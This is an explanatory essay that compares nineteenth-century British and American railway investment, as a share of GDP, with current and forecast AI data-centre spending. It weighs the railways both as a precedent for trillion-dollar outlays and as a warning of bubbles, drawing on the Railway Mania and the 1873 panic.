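# Nineteenth-century railway investment as a precedent for trillion-dollar AI spending

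## How large railway investment was, and how it is measured

Britain in the 1840s and the United States after the Civil War each invested several percent of national income a year in railways. Technology companies now plan to spend on a comparable scale on data centres, chips and power supply. In *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, Liaquat Ahamed (2026) estimates that this spending will reach $800 billion to $1 trillion a year, or 2% to 3% of GDP. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness" (2024) cites the British railways as evidence that such spending is possible, while Ahamed and others cite the American railways as a warning.

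Both arguments depend on how much the railways cost relative to the size of each country's economy. Published estimates range from under 1% of GDP to 40%, mostly because the writers counted different things.

### What a share of GDP can mean

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. An annual share divides one year's railway spending by the same year's GDP. A cumulative share divides several years' spending by a single year's GDP, so it grows with each year included. Dividing it by the number of years gives an annual rate, so 40% of GDP over ten years is about 4% a year. This rate is approximate because GDP changes over the ten years, and the result depends on which year's GDP is used. Comparing the full 40% with one year of AI spending would make railway investment look about ten times too large.

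The amount authorised also differs from the amount spent. A British railway company needed an Act of Parliament to force landowners to sell. Construction usually began about a year after the Act and took several more years. Investors also paid in stages, so most of a newly promoted railway's capital had been promised but not yet paid. Andrew Odlyzko (2010) explains in *This time is different* that the buyer of a £50 share might put down £2 at first. If Parliament approved the line, the company called for another £3 or £5 every few months until the holder had paid the full £50.

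The mileage that Parliament authorised could differ widely from what companies spent and built. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, a study of the Railway Mania of the 1840s, gives figures for both authorisations and spending. Authorisations peaked in 1846, at 4,538 miles, and spending peaked in 1847. In 1850 Parliament authorised only 8 miles, but companies spent £13 million finishing lines from earlier years. Some authorised lines were never built. Parliament authorised about 9,400 miles from 1844 to 1847, but the network grew by only about 6,200 miles between 1843 and 1855.

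Even specialists can misdate railway spending. Mitchell (1964), in *The Coming of the Railway and United Kingdom Economic Growth*, warned readers about a table in an earlier standard history that seemed to show spending above £10 million in both 1833 and 1835. The table listed the eventual cost of the lines Parliament authorised in those years. Actual spending, in the series Odlyzko uses, was £0.8 million in 1833 and £1.6 million in 1835.

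### Britain

Odlyzko's study of the 1840s collects the yearly figures that scholars later reconstructed. The shares in the last column are calculated from the other two columns.

| Year | Railway investment (£ million) | GDP (£ million) | Annual share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1841 | 6.5 | 481 | 1.4% |
| 1842 | 5.4 | 459 | 1.2% |
| 1843 | 4.8 | 459 | 1.0% |
| 1844 | 5.0 | 506 | 1.0% |
| 1845 | 13.1 | 537 | 2.4% |
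| 1846 | 30.0 | 580 | 5.2% |
| 1847 | 43.9 | 604 | 7.3% |
| 1848 | 33.1 | 580 | 5.7% |
| 1849 | 24.8 | 588 | 4.2% |
| 1850 | 13.1 | 534 | 2.5% |

Railway investment over the ten years totalled £179.7 million. That is 34% of average annual GDP in the period, or 3.4% a year. Dividing by the GDP of 1842 or 1843, the lowest of the decade, raises the cumulative share to 39%, so about 40% is the highest estimate these figures support.

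Railway investment was very uneven over the decade. It was little more than 1% of GDP a year until 1844, then averaged 5.6% a year from 1846 to 1849. The total for those four years was equal to 22% of one year's GDP. In 1847 railway companies spent almost as much as the national government, whose budget was about £50 million. Railways made up half of all fixed investment in the country that year, though Odlyzko calls the estimates of total investment educated guesses.

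Mitchell accepted the number, though he thought it needed comment, since a jump that large can look like an error. He suggested that the resources came from higher saving, a fall in other kinds of investment (probably mostly in stocks of goods), and money that investors brought home from abroad.

The often-quoted figure for the 1830s boom, "over 8% of GDP", is the amount investors committed to pay at the height of the excitement, in 1835 and 1836. Companies spent the money over the following half-dozen years, with a peak of about 2% of GDP a year in 1838 and 1839. Odlyzko adds that cost overruns doubled the final bill, which would bring it to some 16% of GDP. His own yearly figures add up to less, about £60 million from 1834 to 1843, or 12% of an average year's GDP. The 8% is not comparable with the 7.3% for 1847, because companies actually spent the latter within twelve months.

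The boom of the 1860s is less well documented. Odlyzko (2024), in *The railway mania of the 1860s and financial innovation*, estimates that investors actually provided funds equal to 15% to 20% of GDP. This total is cumulative, and most of the financing took place between 1862 and 1866, so the annual rate was roughly 3% to 5% of GDP.

Official statistics provide a partial check on Odlyzko's estimate of 15% to 20% of GDP for the 1860s. They show the capital of British railways rising from £348 million in 1860 to £530 million in 1870. The increase is 20% of a GDP of about £900 million, but it took the whole decade, and only £107 million of it had occurred by 1865. Odlyzko argues that the official figures miss some of the period's more inventive financing, and that reliable measures for the 1860s do not yet exist. His range is rough in any case, since he applies the same 15% to 20% to the 1840s,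 even though his yearly series gives 22% for just four years of that decade.

### The United States

American railway investment started smaller relative to the economy. Pereira, Pereira and Hausman (2017), in *Railroad Infrastructure Investments and Economic Development in the Antebellum United States*, find that it averaged 0.6% of GDP in the 1830s, 0.7% in the 1840s and 1.7% in the 1850s, with a peak of 2.6% in 1854. These are net figures, which exclude spending that only offset wear on existing track and equipment.

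The basic source for the years from 1870 is Melville Ulmer's *Capital in Transportation, Communications, and Public Utilities* (1960). He estimated gross spending, which includes replacement but excludes land. By his estimates, railway spending peaked at $420 million in 1871, $440 million in 1881 and $433 million in 1893, with deep troughs in between, and fell to a low of $48 million in both 1896 and 1897. Neither his series nor the earlier one covers 1861 to 1869, which includes the first years of the post-war boom.

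In a 2025 Bloomberg article republished by Advisor Perspectives, the columnist Justin Fox divided Ulmer's figures for railway spending by a modern GDP series. Railway investment averaged 2.4% of GDP across the 1870s and 1880s. It approached 6% near the start of that period and fell to 0.3% in the depression that followed the financial crisis of 1893. The early peak was the highest as a share of GDP, but not in dollars, because the economy was much smaller in 1871 than in 1881 or 1893.

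Ahamed gives almost the same average, about 2.5%, but puts the peak at $400 million a year and "nearly 5%" of GDP. That peak is compatible with Ulmer's because it is close to a three-year average of his figures. Ulmer's $420 million for 1871 is 5.5% of GDP, using one modern reconstruction that puts American output that year at about $7.7 billion. His average for 1870 to 1872 is $393 million, or 5.0% of average output. Averaging over five years lowers the peak further. *Trends and Cycles in Capital Formation by United States Railroads* (Ulmer 1954), an earlier report on the same data, gives an average of $318 million for the five years centred on 1872, about 3.9% of GDP.

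So a writer can accurately give 6%, 5% or 4% for the same boom, and the choice affects how large AI spending looks in comparison. Fox quotes the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky, who compared AI spending of 1.2% of GDP with 6% for the railways. That 6% is roughly the highest single-year figure for American railways in Ulmer's series. AI's 1.2% is a fifth of that peak but half the average railway share for the 1870s and 1880s.

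The difference between gross and net spending also distorts comparisons across the Civil War. In the figures above, railways took 1.7% of GDP in the 1850s and 2.4% in the 1870s and 1880s. But in Ulmer's figures, net spending over those two later decades was only about 65% of gross. Using net spending lowers the later average to roughly 1.6%, no higher than in the 1850s.

Much larger American figures, from 9% to 20% of GDP, have no traceable source and are best ignored. In 1871, 9% of GDP would have been about $690 million and 20% would have been $1.5 billion, while Ulmer's figure for railway spending is $420 million. The upper end could come from mistaking a multi-year total for an annual share, since spending from 1870 to 1874 adds up to about 19% of one year's output.

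### How reliable the old figures are

The GDP figures for 1847 and 1871 are later estimates. Johnston and Williamson, in *Sources and Techniques Used in the Construction of Annual GDP, 1790-Present*, note that no one collected or even defined American GDP before the 1930s, and that the estimates mostly become less accurate the further back they go. Odlyzko writes that, of all the series in his table of the British economy, people at the time had only the one for taxes. Some of them guessed that national income was around £500 million a year. If that had been the true figure for 1847, railway investment would have peaked at 8.8% of GDP instead of 7.3%.

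Economists still revise the reconstructions. Balke and Gordon (1989), in *The Estimation of Prewar Gross National Product*, built new estimates of American gross national product (a measure similar to GDP) for 1869 to 1908, drawing on direct measures of output in construction, transport and communications that earlier work had not used. The reconstructions are least reliable for single years. The economic historian Robert Gallman compiled one of the main annual series for the period, and Rhode (2002), in *Gallman's Annual Output Series for the United States, 1834-1909*, explains why Gallman himself considered it unsuitable for studying business cycles.

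If true output in 1871 was 10% higher than the estimate, the peak share falls from 5.5% to 5.0%. If it was 10% lower, the peak rises to 6.1%. The same error changes the long average only from 2.4% to 2.2% or 2.7%.

The American spending figures are also uncertain, probably more so than the British ones. Fishlow, in *Productivity and Technological Change in the Railroad Sector, 1840–1910*, observed that the only continuous railway series for the period was miles of line in operation, and that even imperfect data on the capital stock began only in the 1880s. To work around this, Ulmer sampled company accounts from state railroad commission reports, on average for every third year. He estimated the years between from changes in track mileage, adjusted for construction costs.

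His first sample of accounts is for 1873, so the famous peak of 1871 is estimated from track mileage and a price index.

Ulmer tested the method on 1912 to 1928, when real annual data existed. His estimates for the filled-in years were wrong by 12% on average and by 46% at worst, and in seven of sixteen cases they got the direction of the year-to-year change wrong. He expected smaller errors for the earlier period, when new track made up more of the spending, but he still called his yearly changes before 1910 "rough approximations" and based his own analysis on nine-year averages. An error of 12% in 1871 would put the peak anywhere from 4.8% to 6.1%, even before accounting for uncertainty in GDP. The decade averages are much more reliable than the peaks, and the British peak is more reliable than the American one because Odlyzko judges the uncertainties in British railway statistics to be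 small.

| Country | Period | Measure | Share of GDP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1835–36 | Committed, not yet spent | Over 8% | Odlyzko |
| Britain | 1838–39 | Spent, annual | About 2% | Odlyzko |
| Britain | 1841–50 | Spent, cumulative | 34% (3.4% a year) | Calculated from Odlyzko |
| Britain | 1847 | Spent, annual, peak year | 7.3% | Odlyzko |
| Britain | Mainly 1862–66 | Spent, cumulative | 15–20% (3–5% a year) | Odlyzko; annual rate calculated |
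| United States | 1850–59 | Net, annual average | 1.7% | Pereira and colleagues |
| United States | 1854 | Net, annual, peak year | 2.6% | Pereira and colleagues |
| United States | 1870s and 1880s | Gross, annual average | 2.4% | Fox, from Ulmer's data |
| United States | Early 1870s | Gross, annual, peak | Nearly 5% to nearly 6% | Ahamed; Fox |
| United States | Slump after 1893 | Gross, annual, lowest | 0.3% | Fox, from Ulmer's data |

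## The argument that railways show trillion-dollar AI spending is possible

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, cites the British railways in *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of "Situational Awareness". He predicts that the world could be investing more than $1 trillion a year in AI by 2027. He grants that the figure "seems outrageous" but uses historical examples to show that economies have spent on this scale before.

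### The forecast

He starts with the training cluster, which is the set of linked AI chips a company uses to train one model, together with their building and power supply. The computing power used to train the largest models had been roughly tripling each year. He estimates that the cluster for OpenAI's GPT-4 cost about $500 million in 2022 and drew 10 megawatts. If the trend continued, the largest cluster would cost tens of billions of dollars in 2026, hundreds of billions in 2028 and more than $1 trillion in 2030. The 2030 cluster would need 100 gigawatts, over 20% of US electricity production.

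Total investment is larger, because companies also need chips to run finished models for customers, and several companies build big clusters at once. Aschenbrenner puts it at $100 billion to $200 billion for 2024. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, was about to reach data-centre sales of $25 billion a quarter, and close to half the cost of a data centre goes on things other than chips. He then assumes that the total roughly doubles every year, which gives about $500 billion in 2026, more than $1 trillion in 2027, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030. As a check, he notes that the chipmaker AMD expected a $400 billion market for AI chips by 2027, which implies more than $700 billion of AI spending overall.

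Aschenbrenner's forecast of AI spending extends a trend and does not depend on the railway precedent. He turns to precedents afterwards, when he asks whether anyone could spend so much. He answers that AI revenue would justify the spending, that the supply of power and chips could grow fast enough, and that earlier projects took comparable shares of national output. The railways are relevant only to the last of these claims.

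### Why the railways carry most of the weight

The best-known precedents on his list are too small to show that trillion-dollar spending is possible. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost 0.4% of American GDP in their peak years, or about $100 billion a year in today's economy. AI investment of $1 trillion a year would be about 3% of GDP, seven or eight times that share.

Earlier forecasters had treated the two programmes as close to a ceiling on spending. Ryan Carey in 2018 and Ajeya Cotra in 2020 both used them to judge how much anyone would pay for a single training run, and Cotra set her limit at 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Aschenbrenner's $1 trillion covers all AI investment, so it does not contradict a limit on one run. The research group Epoch AI calculates that a unified national project could, by the end of 2027, reach a scale of training that its earlier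 work had considered for the end of the decade. The project would cost a smaller share of GDP each year than NASA did during Apollo.

The other entries on the list have different weaknesses:

- Telecoms companies invested nearly $1 trillion in today's dollars from 1996 to 2001, but that was only about $170 billion a year.
- China has put more than 40% of its GDP into investment for two decades. That figure covers housing, roads, factories and everything else the country built.
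- In the Second World War the United States borrowed more than 60% of its GDP. A government at war can compel people in ways that a technology company cannot, and its lenders are not betting on a product.
- Aschenbrenner also mentions the "many trillions" going into green energy, without giving an annual share of GDP.

That leaves the British railways as the only case on the list in which private investors demonstrably put several percent of GDP a year into one technology. If this case does not support the claim that AI spending could reach $1 trillion a year, little else on the list does.

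### What the 40% supports

Aschenbrenner writes that private railway investment from 1841 to 1850 came to about 40% of British GDP, and that the same fraction of American GDP would be about $11 trillion over a decade. He cites no source for the 40%. Odlyzko's yearly figures give 34%, or 39% at most, so Aschenbrenner's figure is at the top of the defensible range. At 34%, the American equivalent would be a little over $9 trillion.

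The correction barely weakens his argument. Spending $9 trillion over ten years still means about $900 billion a year, and British railway spending was far above its average in the late 1840s. It peaked at 7.3% of GDP in 1847, equivalent to about $2.3 trillion in the American economy of 2026.

The $11 trillion figure is easier to misread because it appears twice in Aschenbrenner's list, as a ten-year total for the railways and as a single year's amount for China. Both calculations take 40% of American GDP.

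The railways give much less support to his later forecasts. If American GDP grows by 3% a year, $2 trillion in 2028 would be about 6% of it, a share that British railway spending exceeded in 1847. But $8 trillion in 2030 would be about 23%. Relative to the economy, Britain's railway companies spent that much over the four busiest years of the Railway Mania combined. The $8 trillion would also be nearly one and a half times what American businesses and households now invest each year in buildings, equipment and other fixed assets. Railways made up about half of Britain's fixed investment in 1847, at the height of the boom.

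Aschenbrenner is forecasting investment for the whole world, and the United States produces only about a quarter of world output. $8 trillion would be roughly 6% of world GDP, which is within the range of the railway precedent. But Britain's railway investment reached that level only briefly, and the world as a whole would have to match it.

In a note, he suggests that even larger sums, $10 trillion or more a year, would become plausible if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most human intellectual work, greatly raised economic growth. Here he compares AI spending with the investment rates of fast-growing countries rather than with railways. This argument differs from the railway one because it assumes that AI has already transformed the economy.

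The railways are also a poor guide to his prediction of a single cluster costing $1 trillion, because many companies built Britain's network, line by line. The Manhattan and Apollo programmes remain closer comparisons for a single project. A $1 trillion cluster built over three years would take nearly 1% of American GDP a year, more than twice the peak share of either programme.

### Possible, likely and profitable

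Britain invested an average of nearly 6% of its annual output in railways from 1846 to 1849. This precedent is a good answer to the objection that no market economy could divert 3% of its output to a single new technology.

Whether companies will spend the money is a separate question that depends on what they expect to earn and what they can physically buy. Aschenbrenner estimates that AI in 2030 would need as much electricity as the United States now generates, and four times the current output of advanced chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them. He argues that America has abundant natural gas to supply the power. By his estimates, about 1,200 new wells could supply a 100-gigawatt cluster, and 40 drilling rigs could complete them in less than a year. Doubling the country's shale gas output would power almost four such clusters, which is still somewhat short of the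 total in his forecast. Railway investment's 7.3% share of GDP in 1847 doesn't show whether companies could get enough gas turbines in 2030.

Odlyzko's figures count money spent on failed railway lines the same as money spent on successful ones, so they cannot show that investment on this scale will be profitable. Aschenbrenner relies on the growth of AI revenue to argue that it will be.

### What companies have spent since 2024

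His forecast for 2026 was too low. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) compiles the capital spending of five hyperscalers (the largest owners of data centres): Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The figures up to 2025 come from company accounts, and those for 2026 come mostly from the companies' forecasts.

| Year | Aschenbrenner's forecast, world AI investment ($ billion) | Five-firm capital spending ($ billion) | Five-firm spending as a share of US GDP |
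|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | 155 | 0.6% |
| 2024 | About 150 | 226 | 0.8% |
| 2025 | – | 381 | 1.2% |
| 2026 | About 500 | 755 (forecast) | 2.4% |
| 2027 | Over 1,000 | 1,090 (estimate) | 3.4% |
| 2028 | About 2,000 | – | – |
| 2030 | About 8,000 | – | – |

The companies have raised their spending plans since Wachter and Wachter wrote in June. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up third-quarter 2026 results for the same firms except Oracle. These four spent over $210 billion in the quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion for the full year, up from about $640 billion in their January plans. Oracle's forecast $65 billion brings the total to around $800 billion, or 2.5% of American GDP. Microsoft cut its plans by $5 billion in October, but only because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

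AI spending in 2026 is about equal to the 2.4% average for American railways in the 1870s and 1880s. The estimate for 2027 equals the British railway average for 1841 to 1850. Both AI figures are well below the railway peaks of 5.5% in America and 7.3% in Britain.

The 2027 figure is less certain than the others. No company had issued formal guidance for that year when Wachter and Wachter made their estimate, so they worked from contracts and other commitments. For example, the value of leases that Microsoft had signed but that had not yet begun rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026. Still, after roughly doubling their spending in 2026, the five firms need to increase it by only about a quarter to reach $1 trillion. The companies' own budgets are now better evidence that they can reach that sum than anything from the 1840s. The railway precedent matters more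 for whether spending could then reach $2 trillion.

### Why the shares of GDP are only approximate

Estimates of AI's share of American GDP differ widely, even for the same quarter. In *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom*, Klein (2026) found that the five firms' capital spending in the first quarter of 2026 equaled about 2% of GDP. In *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, Juniewicz (2026) put AI investment that quarter at about 0.8%.

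Part of the gap arises because the companies report what they spend worldwide, and dividing that by American GDP overstates the American share. *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says* (Roeloffs, 2026) reports that the research firm TS Lombard expected world AI spending of about $800 billion in 2026, with more than 80% of it in the United States. The American portion would be about 2% of the country's GDP.

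The company totals also include warehouses, delivery networks, offices and ordinary cloud computing. The five firms were already spending $155 billion in 2022, before the boom. Subtracting this from the forecast of $755 billion leaves $600 billion for 2026, still above Aschenbrenner's $500 billion. This may subtract too much, since Aschenbrenner noted in 2024 that the firms were cutting other projects to make room for AI. The five-firm total also omits smaller builders. Wachter and Wachter count another $38 billion in 2025 from Elon Musk's xAI and four companies that rent out computing power.

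Juniewicz, who works at Epoch AI, avoids most of these problems by measuring investment inside the United States. Epoch AI adds up spending on data-centre construction and networking equipment, plus any spending on computers above its earlier trend. The result, 0.8%, is a good estimate of what the AI boom has added, but a poor match for the railway series, which count all railway spending. Juniewicz's figure for all computing infrastructure, about 1.5% of GDP, is a closer match. The big companies' spending rose by more than half between the first and third quarters. If investment inside the country grew at roughly that pace, the share is now above 2%.

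When an American company buys a $30,000 chip made in Taiwan, national accountants add $30,000 to investment and subtract the same amount as an import, so the purchase itself adds nothing to GDP. AI spending as a share of GDP therefore measures how large the spending is relative to American income, but overstates how much of America's own labour and output goes into AI. Imports make a high share easier to reach, because other countries supply part of the resources.

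### The projection that AI will exceed the railways

Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, makes the strongest claim about AI's size in *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), a paper for the Brookings Institution. He projects that American AI investment will total $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63% of GDP a year. He estimates that one gigawatt of AI data centre capacity costs about $41 billion, then models how much capacity developers will finish. He expects about 183 gigawatts to open by 2032, 117 to open later and another 227 never to be completed, according to *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (EconoTimes, 2026).

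Van Nieuwerburgh calls the AI buildout "by far the largest" in America, 50% larger than the railways (quoted in Brown, 2026, *AI's never-before-seen capital grab*). He estimates that railway investment averaged 2.24% of GDP a year from 1870 to 1890. In a March 2026 draft, he had used 2.4% for 1865 to 1890 and projected 2.8% for AI. AI's estimated lead over the railways grew from about 17% to about 62% in six months, mainly because his projection for AI rose.

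Comparing eight years of AI spending with two decades or more of railway investment makes AI spending look relatively larger. The long railway average includes the slumps between construction booms, while the AI period covers a single boom and stops before any slump that might follow. AI's lead disappears when the comparison uses shorter railway periods. American railway investment averaged about 3.9% of GDP in the five years centred on 1872, although an eight-year average would probably be lower. British railway investment averaged 3.8% of GDP over the eight years from 1843 to 1850, slightly more than the projection for AI.

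Extending the AI period has a similar effect. If AI investment averages 3.63% of GDP until 2032 and then falls below about 1.4% a year for the next 13 years, its 21-year average would be lower than the railways' 2.24%. The difference between an average and a peak is easy to miss. An article from Columbia Business School describes the earlier 2.8% projection as larger than the railway boom "at its peak", but the railways' single-year peak was about twice as high.

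The two figures also cover different things. According to EconoTimes, Van Nieuwerburgh has said that he assembled the historical numbers on different bases, and that the railway estimate may be too low because it leaves out locomotives and rolling stock. His AI figure includes chips and other computing equipment, which make up about two-thirds of the cost of a data centre. Without them, AI investment would average about 1.2% of GDP, roughly half the railway figure. Chips play much the same role in a data centre as locomotives did on a railway, so a fair comparison would include both or neither.

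Most of the projected spending also has yet to happen. The five hyperscalers spent 1.2% of GDP in 2025 and about 2.5% in 2026. If those figures roughly represent AI investment in the first two years, it would have to average about 4.2% of GDP from 2027 to 2032 to meet the projection. British railway investment exceeded that share in only three years, 1846 to 1848, and matched it in a fourth.

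## The argument that railways are a warning

Writers who see AI spending as a bubble point to railway investment in Britain and the United States, where companies raised the money for their lines but many investors lost heavily. British railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value in the late 1840s, mostly in a slow decline that lasted as long as the construction. In the United States, the failure of one bank in 1873 set off a financial panic within days.

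### How deposits became calls for cash

Buyers of most new railway shares in the mid-1840s paid a deposit and owed the rest in later instalments, known as calls. *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) gives the usual deposit as 10%. The original subscriber was liable for every later call.

A small deposit magnified gains and losses. For an investor who had paid £5 on a £50 share, a £5 rise in the share's value doubled the investor's money, and a £5 fall wiped it out. Campbell (2013), in *Deriving the railway mania*, likens partly paid shares to derivatives and argues that they amplified the boom by letting many companies raise money at once. Later calls for the unpaid balance pushed share prices down.

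Promoters typically promised to build for about £20,000 a mile. At that price, the 9,400 miles that Parliament authorised from 1844 to 1847 would have cost £188 million, or 35% of Britain's GDP in 1845. A 10% deposit would have covered less than £19 million of that, leaving most of the money still to be raised. Most of the bill came due between 1846 and 1849, when companies spent £132 million. By the end, few shareholders were still enthusiastic, but Odlyzko explains that they had already spent too much to stop, because a finished line would earn a small return and an abandoned one would earn nothing.

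Share prices fell with the calls. Campbell and Turner's index peaked on 8 August 1845 and had fallen 18% by the end of November. It did not reach its low until April 1850, when it was 66% below the peak, so nearly three-quarters of the fall came after the panic of autumn 1845. The novelist Charlotte Brontë held shares in the York and North Midland Railway that had cost £50 at issue and once traded at £120. By late 1849 they were worth £20.

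Dividends gave shareholders little warning. On established lines they rose from 4.3% of paid-up capital in early 1843 to 7.3% in July 1847, almost two years after share prices peaked. Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, shows how accounting customs could raise dividends in this way. Suppose a company with 100 miles of track was building 200 more and had opened 150 of them. It counted the revenue from all 250 open miles, but the shares that funded a new branch earned no dividend until the whole branch opened. The company might therefore divide the profits from 250 miles among the shareholders who had funded only 150. The historians Arnold and McCartney, whose estimates Odlyzko cites elsewhere, counted all the capital and found that the return on equity had already fallen from 5.1% in 1844 to 4.7% in 1845. It continued to fall, and by the early 1850s the major lines were still paying dividends,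 but at lower rates.

### Why the new lines earned so little

The new railways cost more and attracted less traffic than their promoters had promised. The East Anglian Railway, a merger of three lines that Parliament approved in 1845, is one of Odlyzko's more extreme examples.

| East Anglian Railway | Business plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 87 miles | 68 miles |
| Construction cost | £764,400 | £1,247,382 |
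| Cost per mile | £8,786 | £18,342 |
| Annual revenue per mile | £1,070 | £687 (1855) |
| Annual revenue as a share of construction cost | 12.2% | 3.7% |

The profit in 1855 was about 2.4% of the construction cost, if running costs took the share of revenue that the promoters expected. The business plan had implied 7.7%, and an investor in 1844 could get 3% from government bonds.

The rest of the industry did only a little better. Promoters had promised revenue of £2,000 a mile on lines costing £20,000 a mile, or 10% of the cost. The new lines mostly earned £1,000 to £1,500 a mile and cost 50% to 100% more than planned, so their revenue before running expenses was only 2.5% to 5% of the cost.

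Victorians often blamed the railways' poor returns on fraud. George Hudson, the most powerful man in the industry, was exposed in 1849 for falsifying accounts and stealing from his shareholders. Odlyzko considers him a convenient scapegoat. False accounts hid the poor returns for a while, but they did not cause the shortage of traffic.

Odlyzko argues that investors could have foreseen the shortage of traffic. All British railways had revenue of £6 million in 1845. He calculates that investors were implicitly counting on about £60 million a year by 1850–52, which would have been more than 10% of GDP and as much as the country paid in taxes. Revenue in 1852 was £15 million.

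Railway promoters also had an established way to estimate demand. They employed "traffic takers", who counted the traffic on the roads and canals along a proposed route and worked out what a railway could earn from it. Their forecasts in the 1830s had been remarkably accurate. Odlyzko argues that anyone who carefully examined this record and how the method worked could have seen that the lines of the 1840s would lose money. Almost nobody did, because even the critics were preoccupied with how the country would pay for construction.

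This is strong evidence that the forecasts were unreasonable, though the optimism behind them was less so. Enthusiasts in 1845 imagined a network of 20,000 to 30,000 miles by about 1850, and Britain did eventually have 24,000, in the early 1920s. Railway revenue reached £109 million in 1905. Investors were right about the technology but expected its growth half a century too early. Campbell (2012), in *Myopic rationality in a Mania*, judges them less harshly than Odlyzko does. He finds that share prices anticipated short-term changes in dividends quite well but missed longer-term ones, so investors were short-sighted but acted rationally on their expectations.

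### Experienced investors lost money too

Campbell and Turner used the lists of railway subscribers that Parliament printed in 1845 and 1846 to test the popular story that widows, clergymen and other innocents put their savings into railways that insiders knew to be worthless. Women and clergymen supplied 1.2% of the capital and the working classes about 0.1%. Merchants supplied 31%, and gentlemen, nobles and military officers another 34%. The top 1% of subscribers provided almost a third of the money.

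Many railway subscribers knew the stock market. At least 31% of those living in Scotland also owned shares in Scottish banks. Insiders invested too, with directors of established railways contributing 15% of all the capital. Insiders did no better overall than other experienced investors, and members of the committees promoting new lines tended to choose railways that did worse in the long run.

The 1846 list leaves out anybody who subscribed less than £2,000, and the lists don't show whether experienced subscribers quickly sold to less experienced buyers. Campbell and Turner partly fill in the missing information about resales with the share registers of the Great Western Railway. Many more of its shareholders lost than gained between 1843 and 1848, and women and inexperienced investors were more likely to lose.

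These findings make the railway precedent more worrying for AI, even though they show that the promoters were not running a simple swindle. In the 1840s, merchants and railway directors made the same mistake as naive investors with their own money, so the expertise of today's technology companies is little reassurance.

### The crisis of 1873

The American boom relied on debt. Ahamed writes that the network doubled from 35,000 miles in 1865 to 70,000 in 1872, and that companies raised more than three-quarters of the money by selling bonds. A railway that earns little can skip its dividend, but it must pay its bondholders or default. By the autumn of 1872, barely 100 of the country's 350 railway companies were paying dividends. Some had built lines that duplicated each other, and many had built in thinly populated states where there was little to carry.

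The largest project of the time was the Northern Pacific, which was to run from Lake Superior to Puget Sound on the Pacific coast. Jay Cooke, the most prominent banker in the country, undertook to raise $100 million for it. Ahamed equates this with more than $1 trillion today as a share of the world economy. As a share of the American economy, it would be about $400 billion.

Cooke had sold $2 billion of government bonds to the public during the Civil War, but he could not sell the Northern Pacific's. European investors had long financed American railways, but the war between France and Prussia in 1870 unsettled their markets for two years. The Rothschilds, who ran the world's largest bank, would accept American railway bonds only with a government guarantee. By the start of 1873 Cooke had raised $14 million, and the company had laid less than a third of the track. He began lending the company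 money from his own bank, whose depositors could withdraw their cash at any time.

On 18 September 1873 the big New York banks refused to lend Jay Cooke any more, and his bank closed. The New York Stock Exchange suspended trading for ten days. Within two years a third of American railway bonds were in default and almost no new lines were being built. Ahamed estimates that the crisis delayed the network by about five years. Railway spending did not peak again until 1881.

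Idle lines, heavy debts and a war in Europe had all caused problems before Cooke failed. The crisis also extended beyond the United States, as the Vienna stock exchange had crashed in May, four months earlier.

### How writers apply the warning to AI

Ahamed thinks AI companies are repeating the pattern of the early 1870s. Each company believes the winners will earn enormous rewards, so it keeps building even if it suspects the industry is building too much. The race has pushed them into borrowing, and he fears that a start-up could run out of money and cause a loss of confidence like the one in 1873. He does not expect such a crisis to end AI investment, any more than the 1873 crisis ended railway building.

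Krugman (2025), in *Technology Bubbles*, starts from the Railway Mania and emphasises profits. The railways transformed the economy, as their supporters had predicted, but made little money for the companies that built them. This can happen even without overbuilding, because competition may pass the gains on to customers. He adds that the plunge in railway spending pushed Britain into a nasty recession.

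Roberts, in *AI and the railway mania*, predicts a similar outcome from a different cause. He argues that investors expect more than AI can earn, and that their disappointment will bring down share prices and lead to a slump. He cites an estimate by Gita Gopinath, former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, that a crash on the scale of the dot-com collapse would erase $20 trillion of American household wealth and $15 trillion abroad. People would then spend less because they felt poorer.

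The British figures are compatible with Krugman's account of the recession. Annual railway investment fell by 70% between 1847 and 1850. The drop of £31 million was equal to 5% of 1847 GDP, while GDP fell by 12% in current prices. The fall in railway investment cannot explain all of that decline, because food shortages and a crisis in the grain trade also hit Britain in 1847, and prices fell afterwards. If AI spending fell by 70% from 2.5% of American GDP, the cut would remove about 1.75% of GDP over three years, though foreign chipmakers would bear part of the loss.

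One of these claims can be true without the others. Data centres could be full and still earn poor returns. Large technology companies could write off hundreds of billions of dollars without defaulting, in which case shareholders would lose money but there would be no financial panic like that of 1873. The history supports the prediction of weak profits better than that of a general depression, because cost and revenue records tie the British losses directly to the new lines, while the slumps had several causes.

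### How often such booms end badly

Two surveys published within days of each other in late 2026 include the railways among many other cases. Deutsche Bank studied 19 technologies over 200 years and looked for five market signals that had preceded large falls. Werther (2026), in *Achtung*, reports that AI shares now show three of the five, though the bank's analysts do not think a crash is necessarily imminent.

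*AI股大幅回撤逼近？* (2026), published by the Chinese financial site 中金在线, reports that leading AI shares have doubled in two years and beaten the rest of the market by at least 50%, and that their price-to-earnings ratios are more than one and a half times their usual long-run level. In earlier cycles with three such signals, the median fall from peak to trough was 67% after inflation, about as much as British railway shares fell. AI companies make up some 30% of the value of America's 100 largest listed companies, whereas railways once made up nearly 80%, so a crash in AI shares would hit a smaller part of the market. The bank says recessions or tighter credit usually set off past collapses, and it expects neither soon.

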